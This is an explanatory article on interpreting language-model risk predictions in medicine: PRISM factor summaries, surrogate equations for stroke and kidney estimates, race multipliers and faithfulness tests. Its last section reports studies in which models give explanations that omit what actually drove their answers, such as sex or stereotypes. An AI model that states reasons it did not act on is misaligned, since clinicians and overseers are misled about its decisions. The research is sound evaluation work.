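Each comparison needs its own prompt, so the text version is slower than the tabular one. An apple forecast with seven factors and five background sets per factor took about 330 seconds with GPT-4.1. Eight factors with five background sets each would take 40 prompts per patient.

A model may still produce overlap when told to avoid it. In the worked example for Honeycrisp apples, labour costs linked to a US visa programme for farm workers appear under both "costs" and "government policy".

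The summaries can also include the model's own guesses. For Granny Smith apples, the model wrote that the source report had not singled out the variety's storage as a problem, but that stocks might build up anyway because production was rising and prices were falling. PRISM gave this storage summary a contribution of −0.66, although production already had its own row at −0.74. Without the storage row, the estimated chance of a price rise would have been 17% instead of 9%.

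### Two errors in Mrs Doyle's factors

The same thing could happen with Mrs Doyle's discharge summary. Suppose the model picks five aspects and makes two mistakes. It leaves out that she mixed up her tablets, and it says a nurse's visit is planned when she refused the offer of one. All the contributions below are invented.

| Aspect | Doctor's note | Model's summary | Contribution | Contribution if accurate |
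|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past admissions | Two in the past year | Two in the past year | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Illnesses | Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes | Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| State at discharge | Weight steady | Weight steady | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Medicines | New water tablet; twice mixed up her tablets | New water tablet | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Home support | Lives alone; turned down a visiting nurse | Lives alone; a nurse will visit | −0.1 | +0.6 |

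With the national readmission rate of 13.9% as the starting point, the flawed summaries give Mrs Doyle an estimated risk of 28%, and accurate ones would give 54%. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone at 30% or above, she will not get a visit, partly because the model wrote that a nurse was already coming.

A clinician who sees only the aspects, summaries and contributions has no reason to suspect either mistake, because the contributions add up correctly and each is reasonable given its summary. She can catch the invented visit more easily, by looking for it in the note and not finding it. To notice that the list omits the tablets, she would have to read the note and check the list against it, which is work the list was meant to save her.

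Direct prompting can also go wrong, but it gives the model the whole note. In the apple test, Nan and colleagues ran direct prompting on both the full report and the extracted summaries, which helps separate the effect of extraction from that of adding up contributions. They found the extraction "highly stochastic", meaning it varied a lot between runs, so they repeated the whole process ten times and averaged the results. They don't describe taking either precaution for readmission.

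### How well PRISM ranked the patients

The readmission test used 200 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care patients. Half of the patients were readmitted within 30 days. The comparison methods prompted the model directly for either a phrase such as "somewhat likely" or a probability.

| Method | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, Gemini-2.5-Pro | F1, GPT-4.1-mini | F1, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
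|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Most common of five phrases | 0.639 | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.661 |
| One probability | 0.635 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.592 |
| Average of five probabilities | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| PRISM | 0.630 | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.674 |

Averaging five direct probabilities gave a higher AUROC than PRISM on both models, so Nan and colleagues' claim that PRISM achieved "consistently higher performance" does not hold for AUROC. The differences are only about 0.01, however, and the standard error of an AUROC in this range is roughly 0.04 with 100 patients in each group. The methods therefore ranked patients about equally well, though none was very good at it.

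*ClinicRealm* reported a much higher AUROC, 0.876, for direct prompting with a different model on notes from MIMIC-IV. The gap must come from differences in the models, the patients or the way each study set up the task, rather than from PRISM, because direct prompting also did poorly here.

The paper's claim rests more on F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of returning patients that the method flags:

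F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

PRISM has the highest F1 on both models, but its scores of 0.688 and 0.674 are barely higher than that of a rule that flags every patient. In a sample where half the patients are readmitted, that rule has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667, even though it doesn't distinguish between patients at all.

F1 also depends on the cut-off for flagging a patient. In their tabular tests, Nan and colleagues chose the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of true cases flagged and the share of other people flagged, and they presumably did the same here. Cut-offs with the same gap can have very different F1 scores. For example, flagging 40% of returning patients and 20% of the others gives an F1 of 0.50, while flagging 80% and 60% gives 0.67, although the gap is 20 percentage points in both cases.

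The direct methods offered few possible cut-offs because GPT-4.1-mini often gave different patients the same two values, 0.35 and 0.65. PRISM's more varied estimates make it easier for a hospital to flag exactly the top tenth of its patients, for example. But the AUROCs provide no evidence that PRISM's finer ordering is more accurate.

The remaining measure, AUPRC, summarises precision across all cut-offs. With GPT-4.1-mini, PRISM scored highest at 0.645, compared with 0.627 for the next best method. With Gemini, it scored 0.673, just below the 0.675 achieved by averaging five probabilities.

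### One patient, rated 0.35 and 0.79

Nan and colleagues illustrate the method with a patient who was readmitted. Direct prompting put the probability of readmission at 0.35, and PRISM put it at 0.79. PRISM listed the patient's existing illnesses, intensive treatment, psychosocial problems and complicated needs after discharge as reasons for the higher risk. This list is more useful to ward staff than 0.35 alone, provided the summaries behind it are accurate.

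The patient's return does not show that 0.79 was the better estimate. Many patients with a 35% risk return, and this could be one of them. A method that gave everyone 99% would look even better on this example. A return is 2.3 times as likely if the true risk is 79% as if it is 35%. That would be weak evidence even from a patient picked at random, and this one was chosen from among those who had returned. A patient with the same two estimates who stayed at home would have favoured direct prompting by a factor of 3.1.

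The paper calls the estimate of 0.79 "calibrated", but a single estimate can't be calibrated. The paper's calibration curves cover only the four tabular datasets, not the notes.

The readmission estimate also depends on the base rate. In the paper's apple and football examples, the contributions add up to the printed estimates only if the starting probability is 50%. If the readmission example also started at 50%, its contributions total 1.32. That starting point suits a test sample in which half the patients were readmitted. With the national rate of 13.9% as the starting point, the same contributions would give 38%, close to the direct answer that PRISM was supposed to improve on.

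The model may not even have produced the 0.35. When Nan and colleagues asked for phrases, they converted "somewhat unlikely" to 0.35 and "somewhat likely" to 0.65, the same two values they describe GPT-4.1-mini as repeating. If the example came from that version of direct prompting, the model produced only the phrase "somewhat unlikely", and the researchers converted it to 0.35.

### How often summaries omit or invent facts

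Nan and colleagues do not report checking the readmission summaries against the notes, so the best guide to their accuracy is research on other clinical summaries. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the most recent example, a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers drafted discharge documents for 58 of the children. Doctors removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential.

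Wrongly expanded abbreviations are a worry for PRISM too, because discharge notes are full of abbreviations and a wrong expansion reads as smoothly as a right one. PRISM also never has a doctor edit the summaries before the model scores them, so even the obvious additions would stay in.

In a much larger study, released as a preprint in August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues examined a summary tool inside Epic, a widely used hospital records system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the study's main figures. The researchers collected 706 summaries from seven hospitals and built an automated detector that split them into single facts. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts as hallucinations, or things the model made up.

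That figure is less reliable than the number of facts suggests, because the researchers validated the detector on 295 facts from only five summaries. It disagreed with physicians about nine times. The tool also used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Many hospital notes repeat each other or are irrelevant to the question, so we can't tell from the percentage how many important facts were missing, although Yesil Science treats it as ignoring the other 94%. PRISM summarises a single note, which should be easier.

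The tool's consistency may be more relevant to PRISM. When the tool summarised the same record again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. If PRISM's summaries vary roughly as much, Mrs Doyle's factor list could change between morning and afternoon with nothing new in her note.

The study closest to PRISM's extraction step is *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, from Ghent (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, summarised 30 discharge letters, altered from real ones, under set headings such as medical history, medication and follow-up. Thirty-one clinicians then checked each summary item by item. The layout was right 88% of the time and the content 78%, so a correctly laid-out summary could still contain errors. Missing information was the most common error in every section. Medication had the lowest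 content scores and the most hallucinations, which is a concern for a prediction that may depend on whether a patient can manage her tablets.

The clinicians often disagreed about individual items, especially in the medication section, so some of what one doctor counts as an omission is detail that another would leave out. For PRISM, it would be more useful to test only whether restoring a missing fact changes the readmission estimate.

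Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, found that 7 of 9 test summaries by an old version of GPT-4 were accurate, but nine summaries are too few to say much about the rate. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), a University of California, San Francisco study of 100 emergency visits, found that GPT-4 invented something in 42% of summaries and left out something clinically relevant in 47%. These are percentages of summaries with at least one such error, so they aren't comparable with the 11.79%, which is a percentage of single facts.

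Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the source material. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* cites a rate of 1.47% from an earlier study in which GPT-4 summarised transcripts of primary care consultations. A transcript of one conversation is much tidier than a hospital record.

Doctors also leave things out. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reviewers who did not know who had written each one-line summary preferred the model's in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%. The physicians' summaries had more context but sometimes lacked key details. Mrs Doyle's discharge summary may therefore be incomplete before PRISM processes it.

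The note may also be partly written by another model. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested AI drafts of the part of the record that covers a patient's stay at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. If PRISM then summarised such a note, it could repeat an error already in it, and a clinician who checked the factor list against the note would find that they matched.

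### Adding up evidence from separate reports

An earlier design ties its explanation more closely to the record. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues, 2024) estimated the risk that intensive care patients would be diagnosed with cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). It did not predict readmission, but its method could in principle be used to do so.

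Their system goes through a patient's past reports one at a time. For each report, it asks a language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, whether there is evidence of a particular condition or risk factor. A clinician on the team wrote the list of risk factors. If the answer is yes, a further prompt asks the model to write the evidence out as a short snippet. A smaller language model, Clinical BERT, then converts each snippet into numbers, from which the system calculates a separate vote in log-odds for each diagnosis. The votes combine as

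estimate = σ(*b* + (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*)

where *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the votes from *n* snippets and *b* is the base rate in log-odds. McInerney and colleagues set *b* from how common the diagnosis was in their training data, and a hospital with a different rate can replace it. This structure is a neural additive model: a neural network produces each vote, but the votes combine by simple arithmetic.

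A clinician can check parts of this method that are unclear in PRISM. Each snippet comes from one report, so she knows where to find it, whereas a PRISM summary may draw on any part of the note. A snippet's vote depends only on its text, its date and the search term that produced it, so anyone can run the snippet alone and get the same vote, or delete it and recalculate the estimate exactly. A PRISM contribution is harder to reproduce because it averages a few scores, calculated against randomly drawn background sets, from a model whose answers vary.

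The votes also come from training on what later happened to patients, or at least on diagnoses that a language model extracted from their later notes. PRISM relies entirely on what its model already associates with readmission, so it can be used without any local data, but its weights are not based on patient outcomes.

This simple design has two drawbacks. Because no vote depends on any other snippet, the model cannot account for the fact that mixing up tablets is more dangerous for someone who lives alone. Averaging the votes also means that a snippet that counts as evidence for the diagnosis can lower the estimate. With a base rate of 10%, one snippet with a vote of +2.0 gives an estimate of 45%. Adding a weaker snippet with a vote of +0.4 lowers the average to 1.2 and the estimate to 27%. McInerney and colleagues used an average because the number of snippets varied so much between patients,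 and it worked better than a sum. But a clinician who reads +0.4 as "this raised the risk" would be mistaken about that patient.

The language model still writes the snippets in its own words, and McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that it can hallucinate. Readers can find an invention faster when they have the source report. Stanford has used a similar safeguard in MedAgentBrief, which drafts discharge summaries with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the PRISM test. According to the medical news service epocrates, the tool checks its drafts for hallucinations and links every statement to its source note. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians received the drafts by email each morning and could use or ignore them. PRISM could adopt the same links without changing its calculation.

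Links don't help readers notice omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to link. The snippet system can also miss facts without warning. If the language model wrongly answers that a report contains no evidence, no snippet appears and the reader gets no sign that one is missing. The system also keeps at most one snippet per report for each search term, so a second relevant fact can be left out. A hospital could measure these omissions by adding a known fact, such as a patient's refusal of a visiting nurse, to a set of test notes and counting how often it reaches the list.

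## A simple equation fitted to language models' stroke estimates

PRISM and the snippet method each explain the estimate for one patient. A hospital choosing a language model may also want to know how a fact such as atrial fibrillation affects the model's estimates across patients. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking three language models about thousands of invented patients and fitting a surrogate model to the answers. The surrogate is a simple equation whose weights anyone can read.

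### From invented patients to an equation

For stroke, Han and colleagues chose 19 well-established risk factors, including age, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. They then generated 20,000 patients at random, drawing each factor independently of the others. They drew measurements such as cholesterol from wide distributions that covered both healthy and abnormal values, and gave each patient a 50% chance of having each yes-or-no condition.

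Each patient's details went into a prompt asking for the percentage risk of developing a stroke within ten years. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered ten times per patient, giving 200,000 answers per model. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to each model's answers:

risk in % = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is one of the patient's values, such as her age, or 1 if she has diabetes and 0 if she doesn't. The regression finds the coefficients, b, that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the equation's results and the model's answers. The paper's supplement lists all the coefficients, and the table shows some of them as percentage points of stroke risk.

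| Factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | +4.5 | +3.8 | +3.5 |
| Systolic blood pressure 20 mmHg higher | +1.4 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| Heart failure | +8.1 | +5.3 | +4.0 |
| Diabetes | +7.3 | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| Chronic kidney disease | +5.5 | +5.5 | +3.9 |
| Atrial fibrillation | +4.0 | +9.8 | +6.1 |
| Current smoking | +2.0 | +3.8 | +1.1 |

Each factor shifts the estimated risk in the same direction for all three models, but by different amounts. Atrial fibrillation is a major cause of stroke, because clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. It has the largest coefficient of any condition for Claude and Gemini, but for GPT-4 its coefficient is smaller than those for heart failure, diabetes, kidney disease and coronary artery disease.

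### The same weight for every patient

High blood pressure can contribute a different amount to each patient's risk in PRISM, but in GPT-4's equation it adds 2.9 percentage points whatever else is in the patient's record.

The supplement's example prompt describes a 45-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure (168/108), chronic kidney disease and a family history of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4's equation starts at −39.16 and adds 20.43 for her age, 12.72 for her two blood pressure readings, 5.50 for kidney disease, 2.89 for the diagnosis of high blood pressure, 1.97 for smoking and 4.55 for everything else. The total is 8.9%. Claude's equation gives 14.5% and Gemini's 8.7%. The supplement also lists three direct answers for her, 14.1%, 8.2% and 5.2%, but not which model or models gave them.

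The starting figure of −39.16 isn't meaningful by itself, because it is the score for a patient whose age and blood pressure are zero. To show how much each factor contributes to one patient's score, Han and colleagues calculated Shapley values from their equation for cardiovascular disease. For a linear equation like this, a factor's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. The result depends on which group is averaged, as it depended on the choice of reference patient in PRISM. Having atrial fibrillation adds 3.9 points in GPT-4's stroke equation if 1.2% of the comparison group have it, but 2.0 points if half of them do, as in the simulated data.

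Such a list explains the equation's estimate but, as with PRISM, it does not explain the language model's direct answer, which may be several points higher or lower.

### Ranking 370,149 people

Han and colleagues tested the equations on UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers who were 40 to 69 when they joined. Of 370,149 people with no earlier stroke, 8,612 (2.3%) had one within ten years. This test is much stronger evidence than PRISM's results on the Kaggle table, because it used real people from a known source and the measurements came before the strokes.

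| Method | C-index | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Framingham stroke score | 0.712 | 2.5% |
| GPT-4's equation | 0.711 | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's equation | 0.713 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's equation | 0.712 | 9.9% (probably a misprint) |

The C-index here also accounts for how soon each stroke happened. None of the equations differed significantly from the Framingham score, which researchers built from real patients' records. A language model's answers about invented patients therefore contained enough medical knowledge to rank real people about as well as an established score.

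The risk percentages were less accurate. GPT-4's equation gave an average risk more than twice the actual rate. Gemini's reported average doesn't match its equation's coefficients, which give a risk of about 3% for a person with typical UK Biobank values. The same calculation gives about 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude, matching their reported averages.

The language models were never given data on these 370,149 people, so the C-indexes measure only the equations' performance. Using simulated patients avoids sending private records to a company and prevents a model from answering from memory. But for stroke, nobody compared the equations' estimates with the models' direct estimates for the same real people.

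Han and colleagues reasonably argue that an equation has to predict well for its coefficients to be worth interpreting, but good prediction does not show that the coefficients are right. Claude's coefficient for atrial fibrillation is two and a half times GPT-4's, yet the two equations ranked people equally well. Age probably explains much of this similarity in ranking. In the similar UK Biobank group that the team used for cardiovascular disease, the middle half of people were between 50 and 63, and a 13-year difference in age adds 5.9 points in GPT-4's equation and 4.9 in Claude's. Only 1.2% of that group had atrial fibrillation, so even a badly wrong coefficient for it would barely change the C-index.

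The cardiovascular experiment used 20 factors and covered heart attacks as well as strokes. GPT-4's equation reached a C-index of 0.736, compared with 0.727 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard American risk calculator. When limited to the types of information the calculator uses, GPT-4's equation reached 0.724. Its small advantage therefore came from using more facts about each person, rather than from weighting the usual ones better.

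### Waist size and uric acid

The cardiovascular equations also contained some apparent medical errors. The coefficient for waist-hip ratio, a measure of fat around the middle, was 3.948 for Claude, 0.426 for GPT-4, and slightly but not significantly negative for Gemini. High uric acid in the blood raised GPT-4's and Claude's estimates but lowered Gemini's. Han and colleagues take these results as signs that a model may have learned wrong or inconsistent information.

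However, these effects are too small to base any treatment decision on. The middle half of the UK Biobank group had waist-hip ratios between 0.80 and 0.93. Going from the bottom to the top of that range adds 0.5 percentage points to the stroke estimate in Claude's equation and 0.06 in GPT-4's. Three extra units of uric acid add 0.1 points for GPT-4 and subtract 0.14 for Gemini.

The opposite signs for uric acid could be due to chance. The regression used all 200,000 answers, ten for each patient. If each patient's ten answers were identical, they would provide no more information than one, and the confidence intervals should be about three times as wide. GPT-4's interval for uric acid, 0.014 to 0.056, would then include zero, and so would Gemini's. The answers did vary somewhat, so the intervals should widen by less than this, but Han and colleagues do not describe any correction.

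### What the equation shows about the model

A large advantage of this method over studying real records is that the computer assigned each condition at random, as in a clinical trial. In a hospital, patients with atrial fibrillation are older and sicker than those without it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effects of age and other illnesses. Because of the random assignment, the coefficient of 4.0 estimates how much the words "atrial fibrillation" change GPT-4's answer on average across the simulated patients, even if the model's behaviour is far from linear.

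That average may not apply to a particular patient. Suppose a model doubles its stroke estimate for anyone with atrial fibrillation, from 2% to 4% in an otherwise healthy person and from 20% to 40% in a sick one. An equation fitted to equal numbers of both would add 11 points to each, far too many for the healthy person and too few for the sick one. The researchers could have captured such interactions with extra terms or by working in log-odds, but they judged the simple form good enough for these topics.

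The stroke equations fit the models' answers fairly closely, accounting for 80% to 88% of the variation (R²). Errors in single cases could still be large. If a model's answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the equation would typically miss by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Part of that error would come from the model's inconsistency between runs, and part from interactions that the equation leaves out. Comparing the ten answers for each patient could have separated these two sources, but the paper reports only the total.

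Two sets of scores can have a high R² and still differ in spread. The older paper *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* compared ChatGPT-4's scores for 10,000 simulated patients with a standard chest-pain score. The correlation was 0.928, equivalent to an R² of 0.86, but ChatGPT-4's scores were spread much more widely than the standard ones.

The simulated patients are also unusual. Eight of the stroke factors are conditions such as diabetes and heart failure, and each simulated patient had a 50% chance of having each one. The average patient had four of them, and only about 78 of the 20,000 would have had none. Because the factors were drawn independently, some records are contradictory, such as a patient "without diabetes" whose blood sugar is far into the diabetic range. A model's estimates for contradictory records may not reveal much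 about its estimates for real ones.

Most people in UK Biobank had few or none of these conditions, so the equations had to extrapolate to them. For a healthy 50-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a blood pressure of 120/75 and ordinary weight, cholesterol and blood sugar, the published coefficients give a ten-year stroke risk of −2.9% for GPT-4, −5.8% for Claude and −3.6% for Gemini. The models would presumably not give a negative risk if asked. Negative values don't affect the C-index, but they cannot accurately describe how the models assess healthy people.

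The inconsistent definition of hypertension adds to the problem. The example prompt includes whether the patient has hypertension, but the same factor is labelled "anti-hypertensive treatment" in the coefficient table, and the UK Biobank variables record medication. A volunteer with untreated high blood pressure would apparently not get the points that the models gave for the diagnosis.

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems by fitting a separate equation around each case. They ask a model for a probability and the reasons for it, with an importance weight for each reason. They then change the weights slightly at random, ask for a new probability each time, and fit a straight line to the results. If the model's responses curve too sharply, they discard the larger changes. Their equation covers only the model's stated reasons, not the facts in the patient's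 record. They also warn that it shows which inputs change the answer but not the mechanism behind the change, which is also true of the stroke equations.

### Answers that cluster at a few values

Language models asked directly for a number tend to reuse the same few values, as GPT-4o-mini did for risk of death and GPT-4.1-mini for readmission. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction* that GPT-4's estimates clustered in narrow bands, which they called "streaking". In newer experiments, they found similar clusters in direct estimates of kidney and lung function. Chan and Kwek (2025) reported in *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk* that GPT-4o-mini gave a risk of 10% to 20% in 8 of 18 answers, regardless of how the question described the patient.

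The fitted equation has no such clusters, because its result shifts with any small change in age or blood pressure. Suppose a model's estimates come only in steps of five percentage points, and smoking should add one point. Most smokers would get the same estimate as similar non-smokers, but about one in five would get an estimate one step higher. Over thousands of patients the average increase would be one point, and the regression would recover it.

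Han and colleagues count this smoothness as an advantage, along with speed (the equation is roughly 900 to 2,100 times faster) and consistent results for the same patient. The smoothness is useful for ranking patients, but it can mislead when the equation is used as an explanation. The equation might give two women 11.3% and 12.8% when the model would give both 10%, and a clinician who saw only the equation would not know that the model's estimates were the same.

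Another way to get finer estimates from the model itself is to ask it the same yes-or-no question many times and use the share of yeses. *TRIAGE* found that this beat a single written percentage only when the model answered each question about 30 times, which raised the cost proportionally.

### Race in kidney and lung estimates

The other two experiments tested for race effects. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a low value means poor kidney function. The widely used 2009 equation multiplied eGFR by 1.159 for Black patients.

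*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces this practice to a 1999 equation, whose developers justified it by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. The paper says this led to decades of overestimated kidney function in Black patients. Mensah (2026) explains in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that a 2021 consensus statement recommended equations without race because race is a social category rather than a biological variable.

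Han and colleagues asked the three models for the eGFR of 20,000 simulated patients described as White or Black. They fitted an equation that, like the official one, multiplies the factors instead of adding them.

| Source | Multiplier for Black patients | Result if a White patient's eGFR is 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 equation | None | 55 |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63.4 |
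| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55.4 |

GPT-4 therefore raised its estimates for Black patients by 15.3% and Claude by 22.7%. GPT-4's figure is nearly the same as the 2009 multiplier, so the model probably learned that equation from its training text. Claude's is closer to the multiplier of about 1.21 in an even older equation. This is the paper's most secure finding about what the models do, because the computer assigned race at random and so nothing else about the patients can explain the higher estimates.

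An eGFR below 60 for at least three months is a standard criterion for chronic kidney disease. In the table's example, the White patient meets this criterion, but GPT-4 and Claude would put a Black patient with the same blood test above 60. At later stages of the disease, patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, but Claude's multiplier would raise a Black patient's eGFR from 18 to 22. According to *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021), the race term in the official equation led to fewer Black patients being diagnosed, referred to specialists, given suitable medicines or assessed for a transplant.

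The multiplier changes a diagnosis only for people near a cut-off. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the two official equations in adults in Amsterdam. The newer equation classified more people of African descent as having kidney disease, but the two gave the same classification in about 99% of cases. A kidney clinic has many more patients near the cut-offs than a general population.

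For lung function, the models estimated how much air a healthy person of a given age, sex and height should be able to breathe out. Claude's figure was 0.44 litres lower for Black men than for White men. A lower expected figure can hide disease, because doctors compare the patient's result with it. A man who breathes out 3.4 litres is at 79% of an expected 4.3 litres, but at 88% if the model lowers the expected figure to 3.86 litres. GPT-4's figure was only 0.01 litres lower for Black men, but its estimate of the air they should breathe out in the first second was 0.26 litres lower, so checking one measurement is not enough to rule out a difference in others.

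The stroke experiment did not include race, so it cannot show whether race affects the models' stroke estimates. Chan and Kwek asked GPT-4o-mini which of two racial groups was at higher cardiovascular risk, and it chose Black or South Asian patients over White ones every time. Their pilot used only 12 such prompts, and the wording encouraged the model to name a group. The answers could also reflect real differences in disease rates between groups, so the result does not prove bias in the way the kidney experiment does.

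Hospitals can avoid the kidney problem by leaving the calculation to ordinary software. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 30 invented clinic notes and asked for a European heart risk score. The models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly, and most of their errors came from the calculation. When the researchers put the extracted values into the official formula, agreement with the expert panel's risk categories rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model (1 is perfect agreement). The same division of work would suit eGFR, with the model finding the creatinine result and software applying the 2021 equation.

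### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all three that Han and colleagues tested, and no one appears to have published the same experiments on 2026 models. The coefficients therefore describe only the three older models, and they varied so much from one model to the next that they offer little guidance about any other.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). It gave 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same cases while changing only the patient's race and sex, or a name suggesting them. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the paper's larger study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were too small to matter, although the first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points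 in decisions about opioids. The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether models adjust kidney estimates for race. No standard formula adjusts pain ratings for race, but years of medical text contain a kidney formula with an exact multiplier for Black patients. A model could treat pain cases equally and still reproduce that formula.

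A hospital could check its own model by writing a few hundred pairs of prompts that differ only in the patient's race and comparing the two eGFR answers in each pair. It would not need to simulate 20,000 patients. If the ratio between paired answers typically varied by about 15%, 400 pairs would measure the average race effect to within about 1.5 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to detect an increase as large as GPT-4's.

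## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons drive its answer

Changing only the patient's race between two prompts can show whether race affects a kidney estimate. The same method can test the reasons a language model writes for its answers. The tester changes one fact in the record, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of guides for scoring clinical reasoning, points out that even a complete and medically correct explanation may not be faithful. Reading the stated reasons carefully therefore cannot replace testing whether they drive the model's answer.

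### Two models with the same explanation

Mr Hale, an invented patient, is 74 and widowed, and has atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure. Two models each predict a 20% risk of stroke within five years, and their written explanations attribute this high risk to his atrial fibrillation and blood pressure. The tester then edits his record and runs both models again.

| Record | Model A | Model B |
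|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 20% |
| Atrial fibrillation removed | 11% | 20% |
| High blood pressure removed | 15% | 19% |
| "Widowed" changed to "married" | 20% | 12% |

Model A's explanation is faithful as far as these edits can show, because both facts it mentions affect the estimate and the one it omits does not. Model B's explanation mentions two facts that barely change the estimate and omits one that lowers it by eight points. A cardiologist who read only the explanations could not tell the models apart.

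Real answers vary from run to run, so the tester should ask about each version several times and compare the averages. A one-point drop like Model B's could easily be noise.

Deleting a fact from a record may also fail to hide it from the model. If Mr Hale's record still lists apixaban, a blood thinner that doctors often prescribe for atrial fibrillation, Model B could infer the diagnosis from the drug. In that case, an unchanged prediction of 20% would not prove that the model's explanation was false.

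### Influences that explanations leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave an early demonstration of unfaithful explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, as described in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's team asked models to choose between two people on too little evidence, such as which of two volunteers is incompetent. The team added a minor detail about what each person was doing, which a model could use to justify a choice based on a stereotype. They found models doing this without mentioning the stereotype in their explanations.

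In a simple example along the same lines, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

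Newer models resist some influences of this kind. Afolabi and colleagues showed ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. Turpin's team had found older models susceptible to the position of answers, but these three wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. However, they followed an explicit wrong hint in most cases.

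### Removing the facts a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues also tested explanations without trying to mislead the models. They had each model answer 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, and explain each answer in up to five steps. For each step, they then blacked out the corresponding part of the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

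The paper also reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and treats this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This is misleading because it compares the share of wrong answers that removals fixed with the share of right answers they spoiled, and ChatGPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to fix. Removals spoiled more answers than they fixed, and accuracy across all the edited questions fell by one to five percentage points.

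Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

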